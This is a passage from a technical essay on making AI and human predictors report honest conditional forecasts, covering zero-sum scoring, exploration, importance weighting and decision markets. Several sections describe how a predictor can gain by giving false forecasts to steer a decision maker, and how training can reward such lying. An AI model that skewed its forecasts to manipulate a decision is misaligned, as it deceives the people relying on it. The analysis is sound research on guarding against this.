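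Errors can also add up, because she never returns to a half she has dropped, even if it contained the best option. If each forecast is within one percentage point of the truth about where the search will lead, she can lose up to two points in each round. Over twenty rounds she could lose up to forty, against at most two if she had compared all million forecasts at once. Losing that much would take an unlucky run of close comparisons, but the predictors still need to be more accurate for a long search than for a short one.

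### Predicting the choice first

With capable predictors, the decision maker can skip almost all of the search. She first asks a predictor which option she will choose. She then splits the list into that option and everything else, and asks for the usual two forecasts. If the prediction was right, the named option has the better forecast and she is finished after one comparison, however long the list is (Theorem 7).

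The prediction of her choice isn't conditional on anything, and it isn't scored zero-sum. It has very little influence here, even though it resembles the kind of forecast that caused the original problem. She uses it only to split the list, so if the predictor names a poor option, the forecast for "everything else" will be better and she will go on searching there. A predictor trying to be right about her choice can do no better than to name the option she would choose anyway.

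This assumes that the predictor is sure which option that is. Suppose two options succeed with probabilities 0.50 and 0.45, and a predictor has mistakenly named the second as her choice. If it also takes part in the comparison under the optimistic rule, it can report 0.51 for the second option and have it taken. The false forecast worsens its expected Brier score by 0.0036, and the reward for being right about her choice could easily outweigh that. So it would be wise to get the prediction of her choice from a model that has no part in the comparison. The prediction also mustn't influence her in any other way. If she treats the named option as a recommendation and doesn't compare it properly, she may choose it because it was predicted.

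As with halving, the comparison is difficult for the predictors. A forecast for "everything else" is a forecast for the best of the remaining 999,999 options, so the result holds only if the predictors can find that option.

### Reading a forecast with thousands of outcomes

A short list of options doesn't help much if the person choosing can't understand the forecasts. In the examples, each forecast is a single number, or three at most. Hudson thinks people already have difficulty judging a distribution over ten or more outcomes, and sometimes over eight or nine. A forecast detailed enough to guide an important decision would cover vastly more outcomes.

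Hudson proposes having AI systems group the outcomes for her. The proposal borrows from debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. One system proposes a few groups of outcomes that have something in common, and gives the total probability of each group under each option. The other can split a group if it predicts that doing so would change her mind. Ideally, the first system would offer the fewest groups for which no further split would change her choice.

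Suppose someone is choosing between two flood defences for a town. The first system gives plan 1 a 90% chance of preventing damage and plan 2 a 93% chance, so she prefers plan 2. The second system splits "damage" into repairable damage and a burst dam. Plan 1 has a 10% chance of repairable damage and no chance of a burst dam, while plan 2 has a 5% chance of repairable damage and a 2% chance of a burst dam. Now she prefers plan 1. Splitting "repairable damage" by street wouldn't change her mind again, so she only needs to see three groups (no damage, repairable damage and a burst dam) rather than the thousands of outcomes within them.

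Unlike ordinary debate, this method has a forecast that can settle disputes. The probabilities within a group must add up to the group's total, and anyone can check them against the full forecast, so the systems can mislead her only by choosing which true figures to show. She doesn't have to weigh endless arguments that might rest on lies. Hudson adds that the systems doing the grouping should probably be separate from the predictors, so that a model rewarded for accuracy doesn't also have an incentive to influence how she reads its forecast.

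Even if a system adds up the probabilities correctly, its label for a group can make the group sound better than it is. The theorems about decision rules also assume that the decision maker ranks full forecasts consistently. If her choice between the two flood defences depends on who proposes the first grouping or when the splitting stops, she doesn't have a fixed ranking, and the predictors may do better by exploiting how the forecasts are presented than by making the best option easy to recognise. Hudson's idea is so far only a sketch, and it would have to deal with these problems before a decision maker could rely on it for forecasts of realistic size.

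## Choosing at random some of the time

A decision maker can occasionally take an option that looks worse, to test a forecast she would otherwise leave untested. Machine-learning researchers call this exploration. A lone predictor that gives a false forecast to steer her away from the better option then risks a bad score.

### A little exploration is not enough

Take the two options with success probabilities 0.5 and 0.25 again, with a lone predictor and the logarithmic score. The decision maker now takes the option with the better forecast 99% of the time and the other one 1% of the time. An honest predictor expects

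$$0.99\times(-0.693)+0.01\times(-0.562)=-0.692.$$

If it reports 0.2 for option 1, she usually takes option 2, and it expects

$$0.99\times(-0.562)+0.01\times(-0.916)=-0.566.$$

With exploration, the predictor still gains 0.126 by lying, down from 0.131, because the false forecast lowers its score in only one round out of a hundred and raises it in the other ninety-nine.

Exploration does affect which lie is best. When she never took the option that looked worse, any figure below 0.25 for option 1 worked equally well. Now that she sometimes chooses at random, the predictor does best by reporting slightly more than 0.25 for both options, with the higher figure for option 2, which scores −0.565.

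If she explores enough, the predictor does best by reporting honestly, but in this example she would have to take the worse-looking option about 38% of the time. Her chance of success would then be 40.5%, hardly better than the 37.5% she would get by tossing a coin and ignoring the predictor.

### Dividing by the probability

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives a remedy that works however rarely the decision maker chooses at random. She divides the predictor's score by the probability she had of choosing the option she took, so a forecast that she had a 1% chance of testing counts a hundred times as much when she does test it.

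Write $d_a$ for the probability that she takes option $a$ once the forecasts are in. With probability $d_a$ the predictor's expected score is $s(p_a,q_a)/d_a$, so overall it expects

$$\sum_a d_a\cdot\frac{s(p_a,q_a)}{d_a}\;=\;\sum_a s(p_a,q_a).$$

The probabilities cancel, so the predictor gains nothing by changing how likely each option is to be chosen. The remaining terms are ordinary strictly proper scores, one for each option, and their sum is highest only when every forecast is honest.

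In the example, an honest report now has an expected score of −0.693 − 0.562 = −1.255, while reporting 0.2 for option 1 has an expected score of −0.916 − 0.562 = −1.479. The false report lowers the expected score by 0.223, exactly as much as if the decision maker could observe both options.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) compares the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If students know which questions he tends to pick, they neglect the rest. If he might pick any question, and multiplies the mark by ten when he picks one that had a one-in-ten chance, a student's expected total is the same as if he had marked every question.

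The cancellation also means the predictor doesn't have to know the probabilities. Chen and colleagues point out that the decision maker can read the forecasts first and set the probabilities afterwards. The predictor only has to believe that none of the probabilities will be zero.

### Why no option can have zero chance

Chen and colleagues study decision markets, in which experts report one after another and the decision maker acts on the last set of forecasts. They prove that she must give every option some chance of being chosen if each expert is to do strictly best by being honest, whatever the last set of forecasts is.

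The earlier argument against deterministic rules applies here too. If some final forecasts leave option $k$ with no chance of being chosen, two experts who disagree only about $k$ expect the same score from any given report, so they can't both do strictly best by reporting their own beliefs. No scoring formula can avoid this, even one that uses the choice probabilities. With three or more options, a rule that picks the best option 60% of the time and the runner-up 40% is as vulnerable as the max rule.

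With a lone predictor there is a small exception, because the decision maker acts on the predictor's own forecasts. She could, for example, give an option zero chance only when its forecast is exactly 50%. With a suitable scoring rule, a predictor that reports 50% gets a fixed score for that option, and one that believes anything else expects a higher score from reporting its true belief. Chen and colleagues show that, however she designs the rule, any forecast that excludes an option has others arbitrarily close to it that exclude nothing. A hospital that wants to rule out every treatment with more than a 5% risk of death therefore can't use this exception, since it would have to exclude a whole range of forecasts.

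### The price of small probabilities

In the example, exploring at 1% lowers the decision maker's chance of success only from 50% to 49.75%. She could make the loss smaller still by exploring less, but the scores then become more extreme. Here are the expected scores at 1%, split by whether she takes the option that looks better or the one that looks worse:

| | Looks better (99% of decisions) | Looks worse (1% of decisions) | Overall |
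|---|---|---|---|
| Honest predictor | −0.70 | −56.2 | −1.255 |
| Predictor that reports 0.2 for option 1 | −0.57 | −91.6 | −1.479 |

The lying predictor scores higher than an honest one in 99 decisions out of 100, but in the remaining one it loses more than it gained in the others. Even an honest predictor scores −139 if option 2 is picked and succeeds. Its scores have a standard deviation of about 7, more than thirty times what it would lose by lying. Chen and colleagues assume that experts care only about their average score, in which case this variation doesn't matter, but a human expert might well refuse the job because of it.

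If the scores are payments, the decision maker bears a risk too. Suppose she might owe up to \$10 for a forecast of any option before the division, and can afford to pay \$1,000. Then any option she might take must have a probability of at least 1%. For a decision maker with a fixed budget, Chen and colleagues recommend giving every option this minimum and adding the rest to the best one. The best option then gets 99% if there are two options and 41% if there are sixty. With more than a hundred options, the minimums add up to more than 100%, so no rule fits the budget.

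The average payment doesn't depend on the probabilities, since they cancel. The worst-case payment grows as an option's probability falls, and it grows without limit if the rule allows that probability to come arbitrarily close to zero. A different formula wouldn't avoid this, because Chen and colleagues show in the 2014 paper that every score with the required property is the sum of two parts. One part depends only on the forecasts. The other depends on the option and the outcome, and it contains the division by the probability.

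### Following through

The division is correct only if the decision maker chooses options with the same probabilities she divides by. Hudson objects that people often don't know the exact probability with which they would take an option. They may also become too afraid to follow through.

Suppose she announces a 1% chance of taking the worse-looking option but follows only half of the draws that select it. In the other half she takes the better-looking option, and she still divides by 0.01 or 0.99. Forecasts for the worse-looking option then carry about half the weight they should. The predictor's best report becomes roughly 33% for both options, with option 2 slightly ahead, and it scores about 0.02 higher than an honest report. In this example, the predictor can score higher by lying whenever she follows fewer than about six in ten of the draws that select the worse-looking option.

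A decision maker is most likely to refuse a randomly chosen option when it looks terrible. Chen and colleagues concede that a project manager choosing between two developers won't hire the slower one just to keep forecasters honest, and they call for a more credible design. The hospital's position is worse, because exploring at 1% would withhold extra care from one in every hundred patients who needed it, and seven more patients in every thousand would die.

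Refusing to take terrible options can spoil the forecasts for other options as well as for the terrible ones. If the predictor knows that the decision maker will never take an option with a forecast of disaster, it can keep her from taking any option, including the best one, by forecasting disaster for it. She then has the same problem as with a single predictor under the max rule.

She could hand the choice to software that carries out every draw. That would make the commitment believable, but the software would take the terrible option whenever the draw selects it. If the probability of that is one in a million per decision, then over a million decisions there is a 63% chance that the software takes the option at least once and a 37% chance that it never does, leaving the forecast untested.

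### When the predictor is a trained model

For a predictor that calculates its expected score, a chance of one in a million is enough, and in principle so is one in $10^{40}$, because the division makes up for any probability above zero. But a model learns from the scores it receives in training, and an option that nobody takes produces no score.

If the exploration rate is one in a million, a training run of 100,000 decisions has a 90% chance of never choosing the worse-looking option. In such a run, the model is scored only on the option it made look better, where lying scored higher than honesty. Training would then reward lying, even though honesty scores higher on average across all possible runs. Hudson likewise notes that arbitrarily small exploration probabilities require arbitrarily large amounts of data.

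A developer has to explore often enough for the rare options to come up many times. That is easy if the worst outcome is a poor film recommendation. If the worst option would be a disaster, the developer could explore freely in a simulation and hope that the model stays honest outside it. But that depends on how the model generalises, which no scoring rule guarantees.

### Partial randomization with two predictors

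With two predictors and a zero-sum score, the decision maker doesn't need to choose at random to find the best option. She may still want to, because under the optimistic-max rule the forecasts for the other options can be quite inaccurate in equilibrium. Hudson shows that she can get exact forecasts for some of those options by giving each a small chance of being chosen, while giving terrible options no chance.

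Under these rules, the decision maker sometimes takes an option other than the best one, whereas if she believed one predictor picked at random, she would always take the best option in equilibrium.

The rule must be optimistic, so that only the most favourable forecast for each option counts, and it must also meet three conditions. Let $D_a(p)$ be the probability that she takes option $a$ when the predictors' reports are $p$, and let $p'$ be a set of reports that differs from $p$ only in predictor $i$'s forecast for option $a$.

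- Condition 1: a better forecast never rules an option out. If $p'_{i,a}\succ p_{i,a}$ and $D_a(p)>0$, then $D_a(p')>0$.
- Condition 2: a worse forecast for one option never rules out another. If $p_{i,a}\succ p'_{i,a}$ and $D_{b}(p)>0$ for some other option $b$, then $D_{b}(p')>0$.
- Condition 3: the exact forecast for an excluded option makes no difference. If $D_a(p)=D_a(p')=0$, then $D(p)=D(p')$, which means that every option keeps the same probability.

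Under the first two conditions, every predictor is honest in equilibrium about every option that has some chance (Lemma 8). In symbols,

$$D_a(p)>0\quad\text{implies}\quad p_{i,a}=q_a\ \text{ for every predictor } i.$$

If Condition 3 holds as well, then in every equilibrium

$$D(p)=D(Q),$$

where $Q$ stands for honest reports by everyone (Theorem 9). In other words, she takes each option with the same probability as if she knew the truth.

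The lemma can be proved for two predictors as follows. Suppose an option has some chance of being chosen and at least one predictor has misreported it. If any forecast for it is too favourable, let A be the predictor with the most favourable one. Otherwise, let A be a predictor whose forecast for it is too unfavourable. The other predictor, B, can report honestly on this option and copy A's forecasts for all the others.

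When B copies A's forecasts for the other options, the most favourable forecast for each of them either falls or stays the same, so by Condition 2 the option B reports truthfully keeps its chance of being chosen. B's true report can't lower the most favourable forecast for that option, because either A's inflated forecast remains or the truth is at least as favourable as every original forecast. By Condition 1 the option therefore still has some chance of being chosen. B now ties with A on every other option and beats A on this one, so B's expected score is positive. Every predictor has an expected score of zero in equilibrium, so the original reports weren't an equilibrium.

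The theorem also covers the options that she has excluded. If both predictors made an option look worse than it is, and she would include it given an honest forecast, either of them could forecast it honestly, get it included and gain from the other's error. Lies can therefore persist only about options that she would exclude anyway, and by Condition 3 those lies don't change the probabilities of the other options.

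### Choosing among the options close to the best

A natural rule is to randomize among the options whose forecasts are within a fixed margin of the best forecast. For example, the decision maker could take the option with the best forecast 90% of the time and divide the remaining 10% equally among the other options within the margin. If there are no others, she always takes the one with the best forecast. Suppose four options succeed with probabilities 0.50, 0.45, 0.25 and 0.01, and the margin is 0.10. If the forecasts are accurate, she takes the first option 90% of the time and the second 10%.

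This rule meets all three conditions. Raising an option's forecast can't push it out of the margin, because the best forecast rises only if that option has itself become the best. Lowering one option's forecast can lower the best forecast but never raise it, so every other option inside the margin stays there. And an option outside the margin isn't the best, so its exact figure affects neither the cut-off nor how she divides the probability. (Hudson stated Condition 1 in the preprint for groups of options whose forecasts all improve together, and the margin rule meets that version too.)

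With honest forecasts, she takes option 1 in 90% of cases and option 2 in 10%, and never takes the other two. Her chance of success is 49.5%, half a percentage point below the best she could do. The benefit is that both predictors have to report exactly 0.45 for option 2. The optimistic-max rule would have allowed any figure from 0.40 to 0.50.

The margin also narrows the range of reports that survive for excluded options. To profit from a false forecast for option 3, a rival no longer has to make that option look like the best, because a report of 0.40 brings it inside the margin. Under the Brier score, the surviving reports for option 3 now run from 0.10 to 0.40 instead of from 0 to 0.50.

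The incentive to be exact is strict but can be very weak. If both predictors report 0.42 for option 2, one of them can correct the figure and gain 0.0009 under the Brier score when the decision maker takes that option. She takes it a tenth of the time, so the expected gain is 0.00009. She could restore the full 0.0009 by dividing the zero-sum score by the probability with which she chose the option. The argument for the lemma would still work, because it depends only on whether B beats A on an option, not on how heavily the option counts. But she doesn't have to divide, and without the division the score doesn't involve her probabilities, so it doesn't matter if she knows them only roughly.

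Some sensible-looking rules violate Condition 3. One is to randomize among all options with better-than-average forecasts, because the forecast for an excluded option still affects the average. Suppose three options have true probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. Their average is 0.43, so with honest forecasts the decision maker always takes the first. If both predictors report 0.1 for the third option, the average falls to 0.37, and the second option is now above it. Under the Brier score, neither predictor can gain by exposing the false report, because it would have to report more than 0.5 for the third option to get it included, and that would be a bigger error than its rival's. The false reports are therefore an equilibrium in which she sometimes takes the second option, which she would have excluded if she had known the true probabilities.

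A decision maker willing to give every option some chance can use a rule such as softmax, which makes the probability of choosing an option rise smoothly with its expected value and never reach zero. Lemma 8 then applies to every option, so the only equilibrium is for forecasters to report honestly on all of them, and the scores don't need to be divided.

### Training a model on options nobody took

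Hudson's main use for these results is training an AI system that proposes actions, much as a language model proposes ways to continue a text. The developers want to reward each proposal according to its outcome, but in a live setting they can carry out only one. They have to reward the others based on forecasts of what would have happened.

When a system learns from the forecasts for all its proposals, those forecasts need to be accurate for the rejected proposals as well as for the action taken. A lone predictor that favours predictable outcomes would make unpredictable proposals look bad, and the system would learn to propose whatever is easy to forecast. A zero-sum score with the optimistic-max rule removes this incentive, but the forecasts for rejected proposals could still be inaccurate enough to train the system wrongly.

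If the four options above are proposals, the margin rule gives the developers exact forecasts for the first two. For the other two, they learn only that neither is good enough to try. They shouldn't infer anything else from those two figures, because reports of 0.10 for the third and 0.30 for the fourth are possible in equilibrium and would rank the two in the wrong order. It would be safer to give all excluded proposals the same low reward.

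With partial randomization, exploration also lowers her chance of success much less, because every option she might take is nearly as good as the best. She can therefore try the alternatives often enough to produce plenty of training data. If she explored 20% of the time among options within 0.10 of the best, her chance of success would fall by at most two percentage points.

The sampling objection still applies to the options she excludes. Suppose early training leaves both predictors wrongly forecasting disaster for a good option. In theory, either could gain by correcting its forecast, and a predictor that reasons about its incentives would see this. One that only responds to past scores might not, because the mistake won't affect any score unless one of them happens to raise its forecast far enough for the decision maker to try the option. If she gave every option some chance of being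 chosen, sampling would eventually correct the error.

Dividing the score by the probability asks more of the decision maker, and scoring two predictors against each other asks more of the predictors:

| | Score divided by the probability | Zero-sum score with partial randomization |
|---|---|---|
| Predictors needed | One | At least two |
| What they must know | Nothing in particular; each reports its own beliefs | The true probabilities, or at least the same beliefs |
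| Options that need some chance | All of them | Only those she would be willing to take if she knew the truth |
| Honest forecasts | For every option | For every option with some chance; the rest may be wrong within limits |
| Decision rule | Any rule that gives every option some chance | An optimistic rule that meets Conditions 1 to 3 |
| Must she know her exact probabilities? | Yes | No |
| Size of the scores | A hundred times larger at a probability of 1% | No increase |
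| Terrible options | She must sometimes take them | She never takes them |
| Sense in which honesty is best | Each predictor's best report, whatever the others do | In every equilibrium, for options with some chance |

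## Decision markets: reporting in turn and the effect of selection

In the decision markets that Hanson proposed in 1996, anyone can forecast by trading. Traders act one after another, and each sees the prices set by earlier trades. Each option has a price, which serves as the forecast of success if the decision maker takes that option. When trading closes, she takes the option with the highest price. Trades on that option stand, and she cancels the rest.

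Hanson's slides show how to make such a price out of ordinary bets. A bank can safely exchange \$1 for two coupons, one worth \$1 if troops move and one worth \$1 if they don't, because exactly one of them will pay. A trader who expects war then swaps some "move" coupons for coupons worth \$1 if troops move and war follows. If one of those costs a quarter of a "move" coupon, the forecast of war after a troop movement is 25%. If the troops don't move, both of these kinds of coupon are worthless, but the trader's "don't move" coupons return the original stake.

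Trading like this needs someone on the other side of each swap. The decision maker can remove that need by posting an opening forecast for each option and letting anyone replace it. Once she sees the outcome, she pays each trader the score of their forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. Under the logarithmic score, a trader who raises a price from 0.4 to 0.5 earns 0.223 if the option succeeds and loses 0.182 if it fails. The scores in between cancel when the payments are added up, so her total payment, which is her subsidy to the market, is the score of the last forecast minus the score of her opening one.

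Decision markets give similar incentives whether they are based on securities or on a scoring rule. In *Securities Based Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) designed a market in which people forecast by trading securities, and showed that it has the same expected payoff as the corresponding market based on a scoring rule. The actual payoffs may be distributed differently, which matters only to traders who care about risk.

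### Exaggerating a worse option

A trader's payment in a decision market resembles a zero-sum score, since it is the trader's own score minus someone else's. But Othman and Sandholm (2010) prove that a trader can gain by exaggerating the chances of an option that isn't the best.

Take the usual two options, with true success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25. Option 1 already has the right price, but option 2 stands at 0.05. A trader who knows the truth could correct option 2 to 0.25. The decision maker would then take option 1, cancel the trade on option 2 and pay the trader nothing. If the trader raises option 2 to 0.51 instead, she takes option 2, and the trader expects

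$$0.25\ln\frac{0.51}{0.05}+0.75\ln\frac{0.49}{0.95}=0.084.$$

The new price is also wrong, but it is less wrong than 0.05 under the logarithmic score, and the trader earns the difference in score. Her chance of success falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

A trader who can change both prices has an even more profitable lie:

| What the trader does | Option she takes | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects option 2 to 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
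| Raises option 2 to 0.51 | 2 | 0.084 |
| Corrects option 2 to 0.25 and lowers option 1 to 0.2 | 2 | 0.225 |

The last of these is risky unless the trader is sure of trading last. The next trader could restore option 1 to 0.5, have it taken and gain 0.223, which the first trader would lose. Exaggerating option 2 doesn't carry this risk, because if a later trader brings it back down to 0.25, the decision maker takes option 1 and cancels the exaggerator's trade. The later trader earns nothing from that correction, so nobody has a reason to make it. Option 1 already has the right price, so a later trader can profit only by keeping option 2 ahead.

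Changing the score changes which exaggerations are profitable, but some always are. Under the Brier score, raising option 2 from 0.05 to 0.51 would lose 0.028 if its true chance of success were 25%, because 0.05 is closer to 0.25 than 0.51 is. If the true chance were 40%, the same exaggeration would gain 0.110. Such cases exist for any continuous strictly proper score. If option 2 is only slightly worse than option 1 and its price is much too low, raising the price to just above option 1's replaces a bad forecast with a nearly accurate one. Paying a bonus for success can keep a lone predictor honest, but it doesn't help here, because the bonus is in both scores and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

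The traders' preferred option depends on the decision maker's opening prices. As a group, they can earn at most the shortfall of her opening forecast for the option she takes, so they do best if she takes the option with the largest shortfall. If she knows nothing and opens every option at 0.5, that option is the most predictable one under a symmetric score, and a single trader has exactly the same incentives as a lone predictor.

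Opening every option at zero under the Brier score gives the first trader better incentives, because the payments are then the same as under Othman and Sandholm's score with a bonus for success. These payments work for a market with one trader, but a second trader starts from the first trader's prices and can again gain by exploiting any error left in them.

### Making someone answer for every price

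The decision maker pays the 0.084, because she posted 0.05 and promised to pay for improvements on it. Traders who know that 0.05 is wrong can leave it there and lose nothing if somebody else exploits it.

Two predictors with a zero-sum score have no opening price to trade against. A forecast of 0.05 for option 2 would have to come from one of them, and that predictor would lose whatever the other gained by exaggerating. Both know the true probability, so neither has a reason to give the other that opportunity.

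Removing the subsidy solves most of the problem, but the last trader in a market can still overwrite a correct price. If every price is correct, the last trader can lower the price of option 1 to 0.2 so that the decision maker chooses option 2. The trader breaks even because they left the price of option 2 unchanged. When forecasters report simultaneously, no one can overwrite another's report, and under the optimistic-max rule a rival's honest forecast of 0.5 for option 1 would still count.

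Hudson worked on decision markets early in the project and came to regard the result as trivial. Once zero-sum competition makes conditional forecasts honest, one can fix a market by pairing its participants and scoring the members of each pair against each other. Hudson asks why one would then run a market instead of just asking the experts.

The pairing works only if both members of a pair have the same beliefs. A market is meant to draw on people who know different things, so the pairing fixes the market only when a market is least needed.

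### When the choice itself is evidence

Decision markets have a second problem, which would remain even if every trader were honest. The price for an option is a forecast of success given that the decision maker takes that option. If she knows something the traders don't, her taking it is evidence about the situation, and the traders have to account for that evidence in their forecasts.

Consider a firm that may replace its chief executive. There is a 20% chance that the firm is in trouble, and a new chief would raise its chance of success by ten percentage points in either case:

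| | In trouble (20%) | Not in trouble (80%) | Average if the firm chooses by lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the chief | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Keep the chief | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.62 |

The board knows whether the firm is in trouble, but the traders don't. Everybody knows that this board replaces a chief only when there is trouble. Contracts on replacement therefore count only if the firm is in trouble, and their honest price is 0.4. Contracts on keeping the chief count only if the firm is sound, and their honest price is 0.7. Someone who took these prices for the effects of the two choices would conclude that a new chief lowers the chance of success by 30 points, when replacing the chief would raise it by 10.

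The traders are right not to pay 0.72, the average effect, for a contract on replacement. A buyer at that price would lose 0.32 on average each time the contract stood.

Open Philanthropy (2014), a grant-making foundation, recorded Hanson's plan for markets on the share prices of Fortune 500 companies, conditional on the chief executive leaving in the next quarter. He thought the markets would cost about \$1 million to start and would make a good public demonstration, since the decision is clearly defined and its consequences appear fairly soon. But boards know a great deal about their companies that traders don't, so the prices would reflect what a dismissal reveals about the company as well as the dismissal's effect.

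Hanson has known about the problem from the start, and *Decision Selection Bias* gives his own version of the example. A company has one value if it dumps its chief and another if it keeps him, and the two values together are a point on a graph. Speculators know only that the point lies somewhere in an oval, while the board decides according to the exact point. At the centre of the oval, the company is worth more if it dumps him. But when the speculators average over the part of the oval where the board would dump him, and separately over the part where it would keep him, keeping him looks better. Hanson designed this as a worst case, and says the problem doesn't arise with most other correlations between the two values.

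He also says that it can arise only if the decision uses information that the prices lack. One cure is for the board to promise to follow only the prices. Its choice then reveals nothing about the firm, and the honest prices become 0.72 and 0.62. Another is for directors to trade on what they know, which moves the prices to 0.4 and 0.3 if the firm is in trouble, or 0.8 and 0.7 if it is sound. Replacing the chief then correctly looks better in both cases. He adds that the decision maker should announce when she will decide and measure prices over a short period just before then, so that traders needn't worry about what she might learn later.

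### The trick coin

Hanson calls government by decision markets "futarchy". Voters would choose the goals, and the government would adopt the policies most likely to achieve them according to market prices. In June 2025 the blogger Dynomight argued in "Futarchy's fundamental flaw" that prices can mislead even when the decision maker follows them. Others had made the general point before. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a post from 2015, gives an example of an election in which the winner makes no difference to the risk of a nuclear attack, yet the risk is 1/3 given that one candidate wins and 1/4 given that the other does. A voter guided by the prices would choose the second candidate, even though this would not reduce the risk.

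Dynomight's first argument uses a bent coin that will be flipped only if its contract closes above 0.50. Suppose the coin lands heads either 20% or 60% of the time, with equal odds, and some of the other traders can find out which. Someone who doesn't know should value the coin at 0.40 but can safely pay up to 0.60 for the contract, because the bet counts only if the better-informed traders have pushed up the price.

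One reply is that this reasoning fails for the trader whose own purchase puts the option in front. Buying at 0.45 is safe if others will decide whether the price goes any higher. But someone who pushes the price from 0.49 to 0.51 on no new information pays 51 cents for a 40% chance and ensures that the bet stands. So the price of an option that is unlikely to win may be too high, but nobody can profitably put a bad option in front without some reason to think it good.

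The second example tests that reply. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that side is heads. The coin with the higher price at the close gets flipped, and trades on the other don't count. Bolton Bailey turned this into a real market on Manifold, a forecasting site. Hanson recounts in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that the rules were to reveal the nature of coin B 24 hours before the close. Traders had bid coin B up to about 90% long before that, although everyone knew it was a slightly worse bet, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from the site's newsletter. Adding derivative markets for the two coins didn't close the gap.

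The traders were right to pay that much. If coin B turns out to be the heads coin, its contract pays \$1. If not, its price falls, coin A is chosen and buyers of B get their money back. The outcome is also good, because everybody knows by the close which coin is better, which makes the overall chance of heads $0.59+0.41\times0.6=0.836$. The early price would mislead only someone who acted on it before the close.

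Dynomight then changed the rules so that the misleading price lasts until the decision. Each day, a random draw settles the market (one chance in 30), reveals coin B (one chance in 30) or does nothing, so a decision and a revelation are equally likely to come first. If coin B has the higher price, its contract stands in $0.5+0.5\times0.59=79.5\%$ of cases and pays \$1 in 59%, so a fair price is $0.59/0.795=0.74$. If the draw then settles the market before coin B is revealed, the rule flips coin B, which has a 59% chance of paying out, instead of coin A, which has a 60% chance.

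A loss of one percentage point matters little, but the same arithmetic allows much larger losses. If coin B had only a 45% chance of being the heads coin, its fair price would still be $0.45/0.725=0.62$, enough to beat coin A. Traders could not keep B's price below coin A's 0.60 by selling, because B's contract would then stand only after good news and would be worth \$1, so buyers would push the price up again. This answers the reply about tipping the balance, since traders here price the worse coin higher without knowing anything new about it.

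Hanson accepts that the prices are badly biased in both cases and that acting on them naively would be a mistake. In both, he argues, new information arrives after traders set a price but before the decision, and a well-run market can avoid this. A decision maker who doesn't know when she will have to choose should run a separate market just before each possible moment of decision, with "wait" as a third option. The price of "wait" then includes the value of future news, and coins A and B trade at 0.60 and 0.59.

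That seems right for a decision maker who controls the timetable. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* gives a weaker defence. It says that the coin market is as artificial as a deliberately gerrymandered election, because traders know the exact odds and learn the answer for one option before the market closes. Exact odds are unusual, but news commonly arrives between a forecast and a decision.

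Some critics of futarchy think that traders could create the same problem among themselves, even with no outside news. Suppose a company's chance of success is 0.8 in good times and 0.4 in bad, and the two are equally likely. A proposal for a lavish new headquarters would lower either figure by 0.05. If traders expect approval 90% of the time in good times and 10% in bad, success has a probability of 0.71 given approval and 0.44 given rejection, so the harmful proposal looks much better. But if the option with the higher price were always chosen, approval would no longer be a sign of good times. The traders' belief can last only if they hold private information about the company that the final prices reveal only in part. This is a variant of the problem that private information causes for predictors.

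### Letting a lot decide

Dynomight also offers a proof that no payment formula can get traders to bid their beliefs about what an option would cause if the decision maker cancels bets on the options she rejects. The argument resembles Othman and Sandholm's impossibility proof for one predictor. In the case of the firm, two traders might agree that a firm in trouble succeeds 40% of the time under a new chief, but disagree about a sound firm, with one expecting success 80% of the time and the other 50%. The board never replaces the chief of a sound firm, so no outcome can show which trader is right. Yet averaged over both kinds of firm, the chance of success under a new chief is 0.72 for the first trader and 0.48 for the second, and only the first figure is above the 0.62 for keeping the chief.

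Choosing at random provides the missing evidence. Hanson suggests that the decision maker commit to rolling two dice and, if both show a one, flipping a coin to choose between the options. Traders then bet on what will happen if both dice show a one and the coin selects a given option. Since the coin flip doesn't depend on anything about the firm, the honest prices are 0.72 and 0.62.

The contracts must count only when the choice is made at random. If the board decided by coin flip 5% of the time but all contracts counted, the honest prices would be 0.44 for replacing the chief and 0.70 for keeping him, hardly better than before.

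To save money, Hanson also proposes randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that a futarchy would otherwise adopt, which is less disruptive than randomly adopting changes it would have rejected. A reader asked under the post whether the bets would have to be conditional on the random rejection, and in the firm example they would. If the board randomly cancels 5% of its planned replacements and contracts on keeping the chief count whenever he stays, their price falls only from 0.70 to about 0.695. If they count only after a random cancellation, their price is 0.3, because every such firm is in trouble. Comparing this with the price of 0.4 for replacement gives the correct benefit of ten points, but only for firms where the board wants a change.

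Settling bets only on random decisions also removes a trader's reason to exaggerate. The trader's price can still influence the decision maker when the decision is not random, but it no longer affects which option the trader gets paid for, so the trader does best by correcting option 2's price from 0.05 to 0.25.

Traders have little incentive to correct prices because the bets rarely count. With two dice and a coin, a contract on one of two options stands in one of 72 decisions on average. If replacement trades at 0.62 and should trade at 0.72, correcting the price yields 16% when the contract stands and about 0.2% on average. A savings account at 4% a year pays more than that within a month. Someone who wants the chief's job can also keep the price of replacement high at little cost, since the overpriced contracts lose money only one time in 72. A bank could ease the problem of low returns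 by selling traders claims, at about 1.4 cents each, that are worth \$1 only if the lot selects replacement and that traders can use as their stakes. Multiplying the payments by 72 would restore the incentive, but like dividing a score by its probability, it risks very large losses.

### Decision markets in practice

There is still little practical evidence on decision markets. In *My Best Idea*, Hanson writes that organisations have been reluctant to try them because their decision making is usually quite political, and that trials have begun only in the last few years. He thinks such trials are needed to find the details that make the idea work.

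In one trial, Manifold's traders played a best-of-seven match of rock-paper-scissors against a user called Tumbles, who locked in each move before trading on that round began. Each round had three contracts, one for each move, and the traders played the move with the highest price. That move's contract paid out if the traders won the whole match, and trades on the other two were cancelled. The traders won 4–3, but this is a weak test, as the newsletter partly acknowledges, because random moves would win half of such matches against any opponent.

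The stakes are higher in crypto projects that adopt a proposal if their token trades at a higher price conditional on the proposal passing than on it failing. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways for a proposer to raise the price conditional on passing without creating the corresponding value for token holders. Some of the defences require human reviewers, so the post concludes that a robust version of futarchy can't yet be both automatic and open to everyone. A proposer who stands to gain from the decision can afford to lose money on the trades, so the theory for disinterested forecasters doesn't cover such cases.

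### When zero-sum scoring inherits the problem

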